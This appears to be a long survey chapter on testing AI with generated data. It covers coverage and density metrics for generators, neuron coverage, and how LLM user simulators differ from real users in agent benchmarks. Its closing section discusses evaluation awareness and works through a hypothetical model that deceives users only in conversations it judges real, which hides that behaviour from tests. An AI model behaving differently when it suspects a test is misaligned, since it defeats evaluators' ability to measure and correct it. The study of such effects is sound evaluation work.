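Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so Sajjadi and colleagues sorted the embeddings of all the pictures into 20 clusters and compared how many real and generated ones fell into each. Clustering can hide the absence of a rare kind of picture, because a cluster that holds both clear and snowy nights looks covered even if the generator makes only clear ones. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues restricted a face generator to its most typical output, precision should have been high, but the clustering method gave this version the lowest precision of the four they compared. They suspect that the similar faces formed clusters containing no real ones. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) reports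 that practitioners have preferred single values of precision and recall to the whole curve.

### Balls around the data points

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replace the clusters with balls. They draw one around each real embedding, just large enough to reach its kth nearest real neighbour, so the balls are smaller where real pictures are more plentiful. Together the balls mark out the region where real pictures lie. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated pictures.

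Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two replacements, *density* and *nearest-neighbour coverage* (which they just call coverage). With N real points and M generated ones, and balls only around the real points:

density = (total number of times a generated point falls inside a ball) / (k × M)

nearest-neighbour coverage = (number of balls with at least one generated point inside) / N

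For example, suppose each embedding is a single number, the real points are 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, and the generated points are 0.5, 1.2, 1.8, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.1. With k = 1, every ball has a radius of 1, because every real point is 1 away from its nearest real neighbour.

All six generated points lie inside a ball, so precision is 1. The balls around 0, 1, 2 and 3 contain generated points and those around 10 and 11 don't, so nearest-neighbour coverage is 4/6. Recall happens to be 4/6 as well. Density is 11/6, because five of the generated points lie in two balls each and the sixth lies in one. Density can exceed 1, which makes it harder to interpret.

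Now suppose that 10 and 11 were missing from the collected real data. The generator is the same, but nearest-neighbour coverage is now 4/4. The metric measures how much of the collected data the generator reaches, so it can't detect plausible inputs that both the generator and the data miss. A generator trained on the same incomplete data will often have the same gaps.

A generator can even score lower on these metrics for filling such a gap. If the real data stop at 3 and a generator produces 10 and 11, those points lie outside every ball and lower its precision. A generator that made convincing pictures of snow at night would probably also lose precision when measured against the Swiss driving images in ACDC, which include no such scenes.

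If a particular kind of input never appears in a random sample of 1,000 inputs from deployment, the rule of three implies that it probably makes up less than 0.3 per cent of use. But many such kinds could together make up more than that, and the rule gives no limit for inputs that weren't sampled at random.

### Outliers, k and the embedding

Balls around generated points are best avoided because a single outlier can distort the result. If the generator in the example also produces a 20, that point's nearest generated neighbour is 3.1, so its ball has a radius of 16.9 and contains 10 and 11. Recall jumps from 4/6 to 1, while nearest-neighbour coverage stays at 4/6. When Naeem and colleagues added unusual, often distorted images to a set of generated faces, recall rose by over 11 per cent and nearest-neighbour coverage by less than 2 per cent.

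The choice of k also affects the result. With k = 2, the second-nearest real neighbour of 10 is 3, so the ball around 10 has a radius of 7 and contains the generated point 3.1, as does the ball around 11. Nearest-neighbour coverage is now 1 and no longer shows the gap. The same can happen to any kind with k or fewer examples in the real sample, because its balls extend into other kinds. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use k = 3 and Naeem and colleagues use k = 5, so a kind can look covered when it isn't if it has at most three real pictures in the first case or five in the second.

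A small k has a drawback of its own, since it lowers the score of even a perfect generator. A real point's ball is empty if its k nearest neighbours, among all the real and generated points, are all real. When the generator is perfect and the two samples are large and equal in size, each neighbour is as likely to be real as generated, so this happens with probability 1/2^k. The best score to expect is therefore about 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.969 for k = 5. For samples of any size, the expected score of a perfect generator is

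1 − [(N − 1) × … × (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) × … × (M + N − k)]

For the example, with six real points, six generated points and k = 1, the formula gives 6/11, or about 0.55. The generator that missed 10 and 11 scored 0.67, higher than a perfect generator would on average, so six points are far too few to judge a generator. The formula doesn't depend on the kind of data. Precision and recall have no such formula, and when Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, precision was only 0.68 and recall only 0.67.

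The same reasoning applies when a generator makes one kind of input too rarely. The table gives the expected nearest-neighbour coverage for that kind alone, for k = 5 and large samples, assuming there are enough real examples of that kind that their neighbours all belong to it too.

| How often the generator makes the kind, compared with its real frequency | As many generated inputs as real ones | Ten times as many generated inputs |
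|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Half as often | 87% | over 99.9% |
| A tenth as often | 38% | 97% |
| A hundredth as often | 5% | 38% |

Nearest-neighbour coverage therefore depends on how many inputs the tester generates. This is reasonable, because even a kind of input that the generator rarely makes will eventually appear if the tester runs enough tests. But a score means little unless the tester also reports the sizes of both the real and generated samples.

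The measurements also depend on the embedding. Comparing pixels doesn't work, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values but not the content. An embedding network is better, but only for things it learned to distinguish. When Naeem and colleagues measured generated handwritten digits that looked good, they got a density of 0.05 with a network trained on photographs and 0.49 with a network with random weights. For generated recordings of spoken digits, nearest-neighbour coverage was 0.02 with the trained network and 0.65 with the random one. On photographs of faces, the two networks showed the same trends.

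### Fourteen sanity checks

Researchers proposed a series of new metrics to fix the flaws in precision and recall, but tested each one mainly on the flaw it was meant to fix. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of metrics through the same 14 checks, using artificial data so that the right answer was known. Most checks test whether a metric responds correctly as the data change and whether it comes close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases. Each metric receives 30 verdicts, and the table shows how many were passes.

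| Pair of metrics | Main idea | Fidelity metric passed | Diversity metric passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | Is a point inside any ball? | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Density and nearest-neighbour coverage | Draw balls only around real points | 18 | 13 |
| α-precision and β-recall | Use regions that hold a chosen share of the data, and average over the shares | 11 | 9 |
| Precision Cover and Recall Cover | Count a ball only if it holds several points | 10 | 13 |
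| Symmetric precision and recall | Calculate two versions and take the lower | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | Give each point a probability of being inside | 13 | 10 |

The checks most relevant to a tester are those in which the generated data gradually lose nine of ten clusters, or *modes*. In one version the clusters disappear one at a time, and in the other all nine thin out together. Of the diversity metrics, only nearest-neighbour coverage and probabilistic recall responded correctly to both. Ordinary recall failed the thinning version. Naeem and colleagues had seen the same with handwritten digits, where recall did not reflect the loss of variety until over 90 per cent of the digits were zeros. Thinning is probably the more realistic fault in generators trained to minimise KL divergence.

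Every metric failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, because distance combines all the dimensions. If an embedding has 1,000 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, two unrelated pictures are typically about 44.7 apart. Moving one number by five standard deviations increases the distance only to about 45.0. Generated road scenes could therefore all have the same impossible traffic light and still score well. The α-precision and β-recall metrics came closest to passing, perhaps because they use an embedding trained on the real data.

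Outliers again caused the ordinary precision and recall metrics to fail, along with symmetric precision. In a test with two partly overlapping cubes, none of the metrics stabilized as the samples grew past 1,000 points. Some also had no consistent scale. In 64 dimensions the best possible α-precision was about 0.5, a value that indicated bad data in fewer dimensions, and density sometimes reached about 200.

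Räisä and colleagues conclude that all current metrics are flawed and that none can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They defend their use of artificial checks by arguing that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They acknowledge that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed, but think it very unlikely that enough of them are wrong for any metric to be sound. They also accept that an imperfect metric can be useful, provided its users know which faults could affect their data.

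The last objection seems the strongest for a tester, because someone checking whether a generator produces too few snowy nights doesn't need a metric that can distinguish a sphere from a ring around it. Nearest-neighbour coverage passed both checks for dropped modes and the one for outliers, so it is a sensible first choice. But Räisä and colleagues point out that real data probably have several of these difficulties at once, and a metric that fails on any one of them may give no useful information.

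### Metrics since then

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) tried to give the scores a fixed meaning in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. *Clipped Coverage* counts the generated points in the ball around each real point, up to a maximum of k, and divides by k. It then averages the results and corrects the average, using a formula for its expected value, so that a sample with 70 per cent perfect pictures and 30 per cent useless ones scores 0.7.

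*Clipped Density* limits how much any one generated point can add to the score and caps the radius of the balls around real points. Without the cap, the balls around unusual real pictures can be large enough to inflate the score. One generator of small photographs had a density of 2.47, far above what a perfect generator would score. Four odd real photographs, including one of an almost entirely grey ship, each had more than 10,000 of the 50,000 generated pictures inside their balls. Capping the radius reduced the density to 0.00.

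Salvy and colleagues also ran their metrics through the 30 checks of Räisä and colleagues. Clipped Density passed 19 and Clipped Coverage passed 14, each only one more than the metric it was meant to improve. Salvy and colleagues dispute four of Clipped Coverage's failures. In one, two identical distributions scored 0.947 when the check required at least 0.95. If all four counted as passes, Clipped Coverage would still fail 12.

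When the generated set contained no trucks, Clipped Coverage correctly fell as researchers added up to about 25 truck photographs to a real set of about 20,000. But a gap of that size should move the score by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The score's standard deviation across random samples of 50,000 images was as high as 0.8 points, so a tester who saw only the final score would have no reason to suspect that trucks were missing.

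The newest metric, *CADMA* (2026), accounts for cases where a few generated points cover many real ones. Suppose the generator in the small example makes one point at 0.9, one at 2.1 and four at 50. With k = 1, the points 0.9 and 2.1 lie inside the balls around 0, 1, 2 and 3, so nearest-neighbour coverage is still 4/6. *CADMA* pairs as many real points as possible with generated points inside their balls, using each generated point only once. Here it can make two pairs, so the score is 2/6. The two covered real points left unpaired give a separate score of 2/6 for mode dropping, which means that the generator can reach these inputs but makes them too rarely. A third score counts the surplus generated points inside the balls, a sign of mode collapse.

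In tests with a known right answer, the main score was wrong by 0.03 on average, about the same as Clipped Coverage. Nearest-neighbour coverage was wrong by 0.21, nearly always because it was too high when the generator made too few of most kinds of input. The pairing also shows which inputs are over- or under-produced. One well-known generator of small photographs made too many red cars, too few birds that looked like ostriches, and no roosters or old-fashioned aircraft. A tester can act on such a list more easily than on a score. The method has so far been tested only on images, and its results depend on the embedding and on k.

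However, which metric is better depends on the purpose of the test. CADMA and Clipped Coverage both give higher scores to a generator that makes things in their real proportions. A forest camera generator that makes clear days, clear nights, snowy days and snowy nights in equal numbers would score at most about 0.6 on CADMA's main measure, because it makes too few clear days. Its nearest-neighbour coverage would be about 0.88, and close to 1 if the tester generated ten times as many pictures. Yet if a test with this generator finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is very low. Nearest-neighbour coverage with a large generated sample is therefore better suited to arguing that no failures exist. CADMA and Clipped Coverage suit someone who wants to estimate a failure rate without reweighting the results.

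### Coverage inside the system under test

By contrast, software testers traditionally measure how much of a program their tests run, because a line of code that no test has run could contain any mistake. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks by counting the neurons that the tests activate. It needs no real inputs for comparison, which makes it attractive when real data are scarce.

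The evidence that neuron coverage helps to find failures is weak. Guo and colleagues review 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing, published between 2019 and 2025. One of the first found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the rate of errors on natural inputs. Tests with high coverage did find many errors, but mainly because their makers had designed the inputs to fool the network. In 2024 Yan and colleagues compared test sets of equal size with different shares of deliberately misleading inputs, and found that neuron coverage did not rise with the number of errors.

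A related measure, *surprise coverage*, did rise. It is based on how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with its activity on the training data. But it was not much use for measuring variety. Neuron coverage did increase with the number of classes in a test set, at least while there were only a few. The early measures therefore tend to track either errors or variety, but not both.

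Raising neuron coverage doesn't reliably improve the network either. Retraining on inputs that increased coverage did not necessarily make networks more robust, and other studies found no strong link between coverage and fairness. Generators that searched directly for errors found more than those that tried to increase coverage. Dola and colleagues showed that invalid images can also raise coverage scores. Neuron coverage can still show that a test doesn't activate part of a network, but it can't estimate the missed mass because it doesn't account for which inputs occur in use.

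The internal activity of the system under test may be a more useful embedding than that of a general image network. The system can represent two inputs differently even when the network represents them similarly, and comparing real and generated inputs inside the system could reveal such differences. This should not be the only embedding, though, because if the system can't distinguish foxes from dogs, its internal activity would not show that foxes are missing from the generated inputs.

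### A procedure for testers

A tester can get useful information from these metrics by comparing the generator with real data at every step:

1. Set aside real inputs that the generator has never seen. A generator that had memorised its training pictures would score very well against those same pictures. Remove near-identical ones, such as consecutive frames from one camera, because they make separate samples look more alike than they are.
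2. Split these inputs at random into two samples of equal size, a reference and a comparison. Score the comparison sample against the reference. This *real-against-real ceiling* is the score that a perfect generator would get with this embedding, this k and this amount of data.
3. Score a generated sample of the same size against the same reference, and repeat both steps with several random splits to see how much the scores vary. To find out what the generator can reach in a full test, also score a sample as large as the test itself.
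4. Report the results for each subgroup, with the number of real inputs in it.
5. Repeat everything with several embeddings and several values of k. If a subgroup looks covered with one embedding and not with another, have people compare the pictures.
6. Look at the real inputs that no generated input comes near.

The ceiling solves part of the problem that Räisä and colleagues found with absolute scores. A nearest-neighbour coverage of 0.90 is poor if a second real sample gets 0.97, but as good as possible if the second real sample also gets 0.90. The ceiling doesn't help when the embedding can't detect a difference between real and generated inputs, because both samples will then reach it.

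Measuring coverage separately for each subgroup can reveal gaps that an overall score hides. Suppose a generator of forest camera pictures never makes snowy nights, which are 3 per cent of real pictures. Its overall nearest-neighbour coverage with k = 5 is then about 0.94 instead of 0.97, which most people would accept. For the snowy nights alone, coverage is close to 0 instead of 0.97. Thirty real pictures of snowy nights are enough to show this gap, but too few to distinguish 0.90 from 0.97.

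How finely to divide the inputs depends on what the test measures. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activity, using generated conversations. Classifiers that learned to recognise high-stakes situations from one kind of conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those that learned to recognise whether a reply followed the user's instructions scored 0.80. This was a study of training data, but it suggests that testers can't assume a result for one kind of conversation holds for another, and that some behaviours need more subgroups than others.

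The tester can estimate the missed mass by adding up the real shares of the subgroups that the generator hardly reaches, which gives 3 per cent in the forest example. This estimate leaves out any kind of input that is absent from the real sample. To cover those inputs, the tester needs domain experts to list plausible conditions, such as fog, a dirty lens or a fallen branch in front of the camera, and then has to check by hand whether the generator ever produces them.

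## Simulated users compared with real users

A tester can write single questions in advance, but not a whole conversation, because what a user says next depends on the system's last reply. This matters most for *agents*, language models that use tools to carry out tasks such as changing a flight booking, and that may need to ask the user for details such as an order number. Paying people to play the user in every test is slow and expensive, so most agent benchmarks use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the human side of the conversation. Researchers have recently begun to run the same tasks with real people to see how much difference the simulator makes.

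### How a user simulator works

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, tests customer service agents for an airline and an online shop. The simulator gets an instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent gets a database, tools for changing it and a set of company rules. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the correct final state and gives the agent a 1 or a 0.

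A simulator needs a goal, the conversation so far and a way to stop. It usually stops by sending a fixed piece of text once its goal is met, and if it never does, the conversation ends at a maximum length. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) also told their simulators that users make typos, are too lazy to type much and reveal information over several messages.

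The goal barely specifies how patient, talkative or forgetful the customer is, so the language model fills in these traits with its defaults, as it does for any attribute that a tester leaves out of a grid.

### People in place of the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulator with 451 people recruited online in the United States. Three people from separate groups played the user in each of 165 tasks, and 31 simulators then did the same. The agent was always GPT-5.2. After each conversation, the people rated the agent in a survey, and language models rated it on the same questions.

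To summarise the comparison, the team introduced the *User-Sim Index*, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. The first four compare behaviour: style, how the user gives information, how the user asks for or expresses clarity, and how the user reacts to errors. Each averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, then

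score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's, which gives a score of 48. For the fifth score, which concerns outcomes, the team sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level, and subtracted the weighted average difference from 100. The sixth score measures how closely the survey ratings agree.

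| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Best simulator on this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

The figures for people come from comparing the three groups of people with one another, so they are a realistic ceiling for the simulators. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, 76.0 against 92.7 for people. Because the index is an average, it can mislead someone who cares about only one part of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the success rates as closely as one group of people reproduced another's, yet its index was 60.3, mainly because its messages were so unlike a customer's.

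### How simulators make the task easier

People wrote much shorter messages than the simulators did. About 29 per cent of the people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier gave just a name and postcode when asked for identification, and added further details only on request. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember its order number, and finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

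Simulated users also complained less. When an agent pulled up the wrong reservation, a real user bluntly told it so twice. In a similar situation, GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and moved on to another request. It changed course in 19.1 per cent of its messages, compared with 8.4 per cent for people. These figures come from matching words in all messages, so they include some messages unrelated to agent errors.

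The agent succeeded on 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and on up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because a cooperative customer who explains everything at once spares the agent the hard parts of the job.

This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't change one behaviour at a time to see which mattered. Some of the gap may also come from the human participants, who were paid to play a role and could spoil a task by misreading their instructions, which a customer with a real problem wouldn't do. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulator, all from a similar experiment. They blamed the user alone for 62 per cent of the failures with people and 40 per cent of those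 with the simulator. Real customers make mistakes too, though probably different ones. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove careless role-playing, which should have reduced this problem.

Success is also hard to define. People considered their task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it marked as successes. Language models were also a poor substitute for people's opinions. GPT-5.1 gave the agent far higher ratings than the participants did for seeming human, but slightly lower ratings for completing the task.

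To make the simulator more realistic, the team tried a prompt on 50 tasks that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people on those tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from people's 6 per cent. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the success rates moved further from the human ones. This shows that correcting one habit can make another worse, though a better prompt might work.

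### Which users the simulator resembles

An average over all users can hide large differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues ran 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. Among Americans, the agent succeeded on 50.6 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were in that age group. The agent's success rates with simulated users differed from its rates with African American Vernacular English speakers by about 20 percentage points on average across difficulty levels, compared with 12 for Standard American English speakers.

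Unlike Zhou and colleagues, this team found that the simulator didn't always make tasks look easier. On tasks where the agent had failed all five runs with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with American users. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with American users 39.0 per cent of the time. The first result may be partly chance, because the team sorted the tasks by difficulty using only those five runs. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so it would probably have done better on some of the tasks it always failed in a new set of simulated runs too.

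### Five hundred kinds of behaviour

The User-Sim Index compares averages, so a simulator could score well by playing the same average customer every time. Mehri and colleagues compared the whole range of behaviour instead. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and used a language model to extract the user's goal from each. Each of 24 simulators then pursued the same goals in conversations with a Qwen model as the assistant.

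The comparison has four steps:

1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation on six facets: how the user makes requests, responds to the assistant, gives background and writes, plus two standard ways of labelling what each message does, such as thanking or rejecting. It leaves out the topic.
2. The team computes an embedding of each description.
3. A clustering program sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
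4. The team compares the share of real conversations in each group with the share of simulated ones, using the KL divergence in both directions.

The forward KL divergence averages over real users and is high when the simulator misses behaviours that they show. The backward divergence averages over simulated users and is high when the simulator invents behaviours. A group with 10 per cent of the real conversations and 1 per cent of the simulated ones adds 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, to the forward figure and slightly lowers the backward one. Before calculating the divergences, the team added a small constant to each group's share to keep the results finite. This shrinks the figures, so they are useful for comparing simulators but don't give the proportion of real behaviour that a simulator misses.

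When the team skipped the first step and embedded the conversations themselves, the simulators looked much closer to people, because both were talking about the same topics. To check that the groups made sense, the team showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing.

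| User | Coding: missed (forward) | Coding: invented (backward) | Writing: missed (forward) | Writing: invented (backward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.482 | 0.489 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.471 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.438 | 0.430 | 0.605 | 0.608 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.514 | 0.519 |
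| UserLM-8b | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.424 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mixed | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.462 | 0.470 |

GPT-5.4's forward figure was about ten times the figure for two sets of real users with similar goals on coding, and about thirty times on writing. Some of this gap may be due to the assistant, since the simulators talked to Qwen, all the real users talked to ChatGPT, and people adapt to whatever they are talking to. The extracted goals also leave out background that the original users had in mind. WildChat's users found the chatbot on a site for software developers, so they aren't typical of the public.

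When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users on coding tasks, it missed behaviours such as terse messages, bare commands and purely businesslike exchanges. It also added enthusiasm that real users didn't show, with simulated users who said "wow", thanked the assistant repeatedly and said goodbye. It was good at simulating users who asked for alternatives, rejected proposed solutions and pointed out errors. In the customer service study, by contrast, simulators rarely pushed back, so a simulator's weaknesses on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

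### Combining simulators

Many of the simulators behaved alike, especially those from the same company, but a few behaved differently. The team therefore tried mixing pairs, choosing one of the two at random for each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the forward figure on coding from 0.260 for the better of the two to 0.236, a 9 per cent improvement. Mixing gemma-4-31B-it with UserLM-8b, which behaves unlike most others, lowered it from 0.311 to 0.269. Adding a second simulator can also make the result worse. Pairing the same gemma model with the more similar Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the figure to 0.364.

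The best of these mixtures is still about nine times as far from real users as other real users are. However, mixing may help more than this suggests when the tester wants to argue that no failures exist. For that purpose, only one of the two simulators needs to produce a given behaviour, and an even mixture produces it at least half as often as that simulator would alone.

### Trained simulators and stronger models

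The two large studies have different results for models trained specifically to imitate users. HumanLM-opinion had a User-Sim Index of 46.9, the lowest of all 31 simulators, but it came close to GPT-5.4 on coding in Mehri and colleagues' comparison. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index and had the lowest forward figure of any single simulator on writing. Its writing result is less impressive than it looks because its developers trained it on WildChat, which overlaps with the test conversations.

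The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A τ-bench customer must follow detailed instructions, and small trained models are bad at this. With all four of the trained simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, the agent's success rate fell below the human level, which they attribute to the simulators failing at their role. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of the human conversations in *CUEing User Simulators* and found a similar result. UserLM's success rate differed from the human rate by 39 percentage points, compared with 21 for an ordinary model of the same size with a plain prompt. WildChat goals are much looser, so writing like a person matters more.

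Newer training methods try to make simulators both stay on task and sound natural. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes UserLM-2.0, which learns from real users' messages and then gets rewards for conveying its whole goal and for sounding natural. A second model judges naturalness, and the researchers keep retraining it to tell simulated conversations from real ones, like the discriminator in a GAN. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a trained simulator with 9 billion parameters scored 94.0 for matching the behaviour of real users, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. The low scores of earlier trained simulators therefore don't show that training is the wrong approach.

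Stronger general models are not reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the User-Sim Index, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two best models in the WildChat comparison. There, larger models did consistently better in only two model families, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat a 70-billion-parameter one on both tasks. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was not much better than an 8-billion-parameter model at passing for a particular user.

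One reason may be that developers train these models to be helpful, thorough and polite assistants. Mehri and colleagues compared a small Qwen model before and after this training, and the earlier version was closer to real users on writing, with a forward figure of 0.554 compared with 0.597 for the trained version. This is only one pair of models, but the result fits the evidence that preference training causes mode collapse.

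A more human-like simulator also doesn't necessarily give more accurate results. Kantharuban and Mueller tested a method that gives the simulator a realistic persona. With one Gemini model, it made the simulated users harder to tell from people, but the agent's success rate was 34 points from its rate with real users, compared with 21 points for a plain prompt. Their own method, which uses real conversations to produce instructions for the simulator, reduced the gap to 12 points. But with a GPT model, it did no better than the plain prompt, at 9 points.

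### Errors that change a ranking

A simulator that inflates every agent's score by the same amount can still be used to choose the best agent. The ranking can go wrong when the simulator inflates some agents' scores more than others.

Suppose 60 per cent of a shop's real customers leave out something important when they ask for help. Agent A asks good questions and succeeds 70 per cent of the time whether or not anything is missing. Agent B rarely asks questions, and succeeds 85 per cent of the time with complete information but only 45 per cent without it. With real customers, A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and B 61 per cent. With a simulator that always gives complete information at the start, A still succeeds 70 per cent of the time but B succeeds 85 per cent, so the shop would choose the wrong agent.

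Suppose instead that the simulator strays from its goal in 30 per cent of conversations, whichever agent it is talking to, causing those conversations to fail. The scores drop to 49 and 43 per cent. The better agent still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 9 points to about 6, so the tester needs roughly twice as many conversations to detect it.

| Simulator's error | Agents that benefit most | Likely effect |
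|---|---|---|
| Is too polite | None in particular | Little change |
| Loses track of its own goal | None in particular | Lower scores and smaller gaps |
| Gives all the information at once | Those that ask too few questions | Can change the ranking |
| Doesn't object to mistakes | Those that handle complaints badly | Can change the ranking |
| Accepts unfinished work | Those that announce success too early | Can change the ranking |
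| Writes in only one dialect | Those that misunderstand other dialects | Can change the ranking |
| Prefers one agent | That agent | Changes the ranking if the agents are close |

These effects also depend on the benchmark's scoring method. In τ-bench, a program scores the agent by checking the database, so a simulator biased toward one agent can raise that agent's score only through the simulator's messages. If the score is the simulated user's approval, the bias affects it directly.

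In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026; a different Zhou) studied this second kind of test, in which users and agents work together on projects such as web apps and games. They gave a simulator ten deliberate faults, one at a time, and checked whether existing measures of simulator quality detected each one. Three earlier sets of measures all failed to detect the fault when the simulator excused one agent's errors, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. The combined scores from those sets were even better for simulators that approved broken work.

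To remedy this, the team measures the ranking of the agents directly. A language model labels each user's reactions as accepting, correcting or rejecting the work, and the team compares the ranking based on simulated users' reactions with the ranking based on real users' reactions. This measure detected the favouritism. Of six simulators, the one that behaved most like real users did not come closest to the real ranking. Ending simulated conversations too early even raised some realism scores, because the normal simulator talked for longer than people do.

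There is little other evidence on rankings. The human experiments on τ-bench each used a single agent, and Kantharuban and Mueller say no one has tested whether better simulators preserve the order of agents. *HAS-Bench* (2026) reports that agents kept their order when they faced the same simulator, but the comparison covered only two agents, and the simulator was GPT-4.1, the same model as the winning agent.

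A tester should at least use the same simulator, version and prompt for every agent. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulator, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. A leaderboard that mixes simulators could therefore put two equally good agents about nine points apart.

Repeating the ranking with a simulator that behaves differently also helps, although the order may hold only because of behaviour the two simulators share, such as giving too much information. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators first, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the order holds. This check can confirm large differences between agents but not small ones. With 165 separate conversations per agent and success rates around 60 per cent, the difference between two agents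 has a standard error of about 5 points, so a real lead of 5 points could easily disappear or reverse in the results.

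## Generated conversations that models recognise as tests

A simulated user who writes unlike a person can make a task too easy. The odd writing can also trigger evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises the conversation as a test and may behave differently from how it would with a real user. This makes low fidelity a bigger problem for language models than for simple image classifiers. A badly redrawn night picture can give a misleading result because it differs from real ones, but a simple classifier doesn't also change its behaviour because it has recognised a test.

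Suppose a model deceives its user in 2 per cent of the conversations it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is 1.9 per cent. If it recognises 99.9 per cent of generated conversations as tests, its failure rate on them is 0.002 per cent, so 10,000 generated conversations will probably show no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.03 per cent, but the failure rate in use is over sixty times that. Generating conversations on more topics and with more kinds of user would not help, because the model would recognise nearly all of those too.

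The error can also go the other way, since a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has inferred that nothing there has consequences. In both cases, the error arises because the model suspects it is being tested at different rates in tests and in real use. If it were equally suspicious in both, in the same situations, the test would correctly show how it behaves in real use.

### How often models notice, and whether it matters

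Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real transcript, where 0.5 is guessing. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three companies' families. Many of the tests were short exam-style questions, so these scores don't measure how well models recognise a carefully written conversation as a test. Because the models were asked directly, the scores also don't show whether they would consider the question unprompted.

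Testers search a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for unprompted remarks about being tested. This gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing it down. Anthropic reports significantly more of these remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because they were so frequent.

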